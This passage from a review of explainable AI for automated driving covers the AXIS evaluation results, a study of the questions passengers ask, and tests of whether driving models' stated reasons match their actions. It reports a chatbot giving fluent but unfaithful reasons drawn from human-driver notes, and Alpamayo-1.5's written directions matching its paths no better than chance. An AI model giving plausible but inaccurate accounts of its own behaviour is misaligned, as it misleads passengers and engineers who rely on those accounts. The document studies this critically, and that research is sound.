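Gyevnár and colleagues report that correctness rose by 7.67% to 17.83%, although the averages in the table imply a slightly wider range, about 7% to 21%. Goal prediction improved for four models, while manoeuvre prediction improved for two and got worse for three. With only 22 questions, a rise of 0.14 means three more correct answers. Without any explanation, Claude chose the right goal 56% of the time and the right manoeuvre 53%, so DeepSeek-R1's explanations slightly lowered its accuracy on both.

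The correctness gains are probably too high. AXIS drafts an explanation in every round, and the researchers counted only the one with the best combined score for correctness and preference. They had no such choice of drafts for the language models working alone. If the drafts differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five would average 0.58 points above a typical one, which is larger than four of the five gains in the table. The actual effect of this selection on correctness should be smaller, because preference also counted and successive drafts resemble each other. The researchers say that drafts from intermediate rounds could also beat the baseline.

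The reference descriptions are not perfect either. In one scenario the car moves right to prepare for a right turn, but the description Claude used has it moving left.

### What passengers ask

Both projects started from questions that researchers had written. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) let people ask their own. They showed 17 participants six videos, supposedly recorded by a self-driving car, including crashes and near-crashes. The participants then typed more than 300 questions to the car, and a researcher secretly wrote the replies.

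| Subject | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Checking their own theory of events | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenging a decision | 18.5% | "Can you slow down?" |
| The car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" |

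Attributions would answer few of these questions. A SHAP value might help with the one about rain, but not with whether anyone was hurt. Counterfactuals would not answer most of them either, since participants seldom asked "what if" or "why not" directly. Participants usually followed a question with three or four more, which suggests that a single explanation of any kind would often leave them unsatisfied.

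In a second study with 83 people, Molaei and colleagues compared a written account of each incident with a chatbot that answered questions. The median score on a quiz about the incidents was 57 with the video alone, 58 with the chatbot, and 65 with the written account, with or without the chatbot. The quiz and the written account came from the same notes, so the higher scores may partly reflect memory of the text.

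Those notes described human drivers, because the videos came from a study of ordinary driving. When one participant asked why the car had got so close to the vehicle ahead, the chatbot replied that its attention had been on communication, which presumably described a distracted person. The answer was fluent and matched the notes, but it could not be faithful to a driving model because no model was driving the car.

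### Reasons that do not match the driving

Real driving models can also give plausible reasons that are wrong. Manalu and colleagues compared models' written reasoning with their planned paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its planned path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its written direction in 187 of 202 scenes.

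Even AutoVLA's reasons seem to have had little influence on its driving. In the rewriting test described earlier, on one set of scenes, changing the meaning of its stated decision moved its path on average at most 0.20 metres more than a rewording that kept the meaning, compared with 2.37 metres for blanking the cameras. The reason and the path may agree because both follow the same navigation instruction. That agreement is enough for a passenger who wants to know which way the car will go, but it could mislead an engineer who wants to know why.

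Other tests also found a weak link between what a model says about a scene and how well it drives. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths (the correlation was −0.1), and the most accurate planner ranked seventh on the questions. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a model trained without any camera input planned about as well as one that reasoned in words about what it saw.

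AXIS has better evidence of fidelity for its counterfactuals, because they come from running the car's actual planner. An engineer can check a claim like "without the other car, it would have stayed in its lane" against the simulation record. But the simulator also has to predict how other drivers would have reacted. In the AXIS tests, the same simulator produced both the original scene and the altered ones, so these predictions were correct by definition. On a real road, nobody can observe what another driver would have done. The simulator could also be missing a hidden parked car, which could make a sensible lane change look pointless.

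The purpose of a manoeuvre is harder to verify. For the lane change above, o4-mini wrote that the car moved over to maintain its speed and clear the junction, while Llama suggested that it was avoiding a conflict or making space. The simulated planner has an explicit reward, so an engineer could compare the other parts of the reward with the time the car would have lost by staying in its lane. A network trained to imitate human drivers has no explicit reward to examine in this way.

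Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that a company could shift responsibility by describing a car's behaviour in terms of purpose. Saying that a car "wanted" to avoid a pedestrian may draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

Developers still need information that a statement of purpose leaves out, such as which input made a car brake for no reason. The AXIS researchers used Shapley values to answer a similar question about what information to give the language model. They treated the road layout, the vehicles' positions and speeds, two kinds of manoeuvre description and the writing style as five features, with the correctness score as the output. Descriptions of whole manoeuvres, such as "change lanes", helped both models tested. Lists of positions and speeds were more useful to the larger model, so the researchers left them out for the smaller one.
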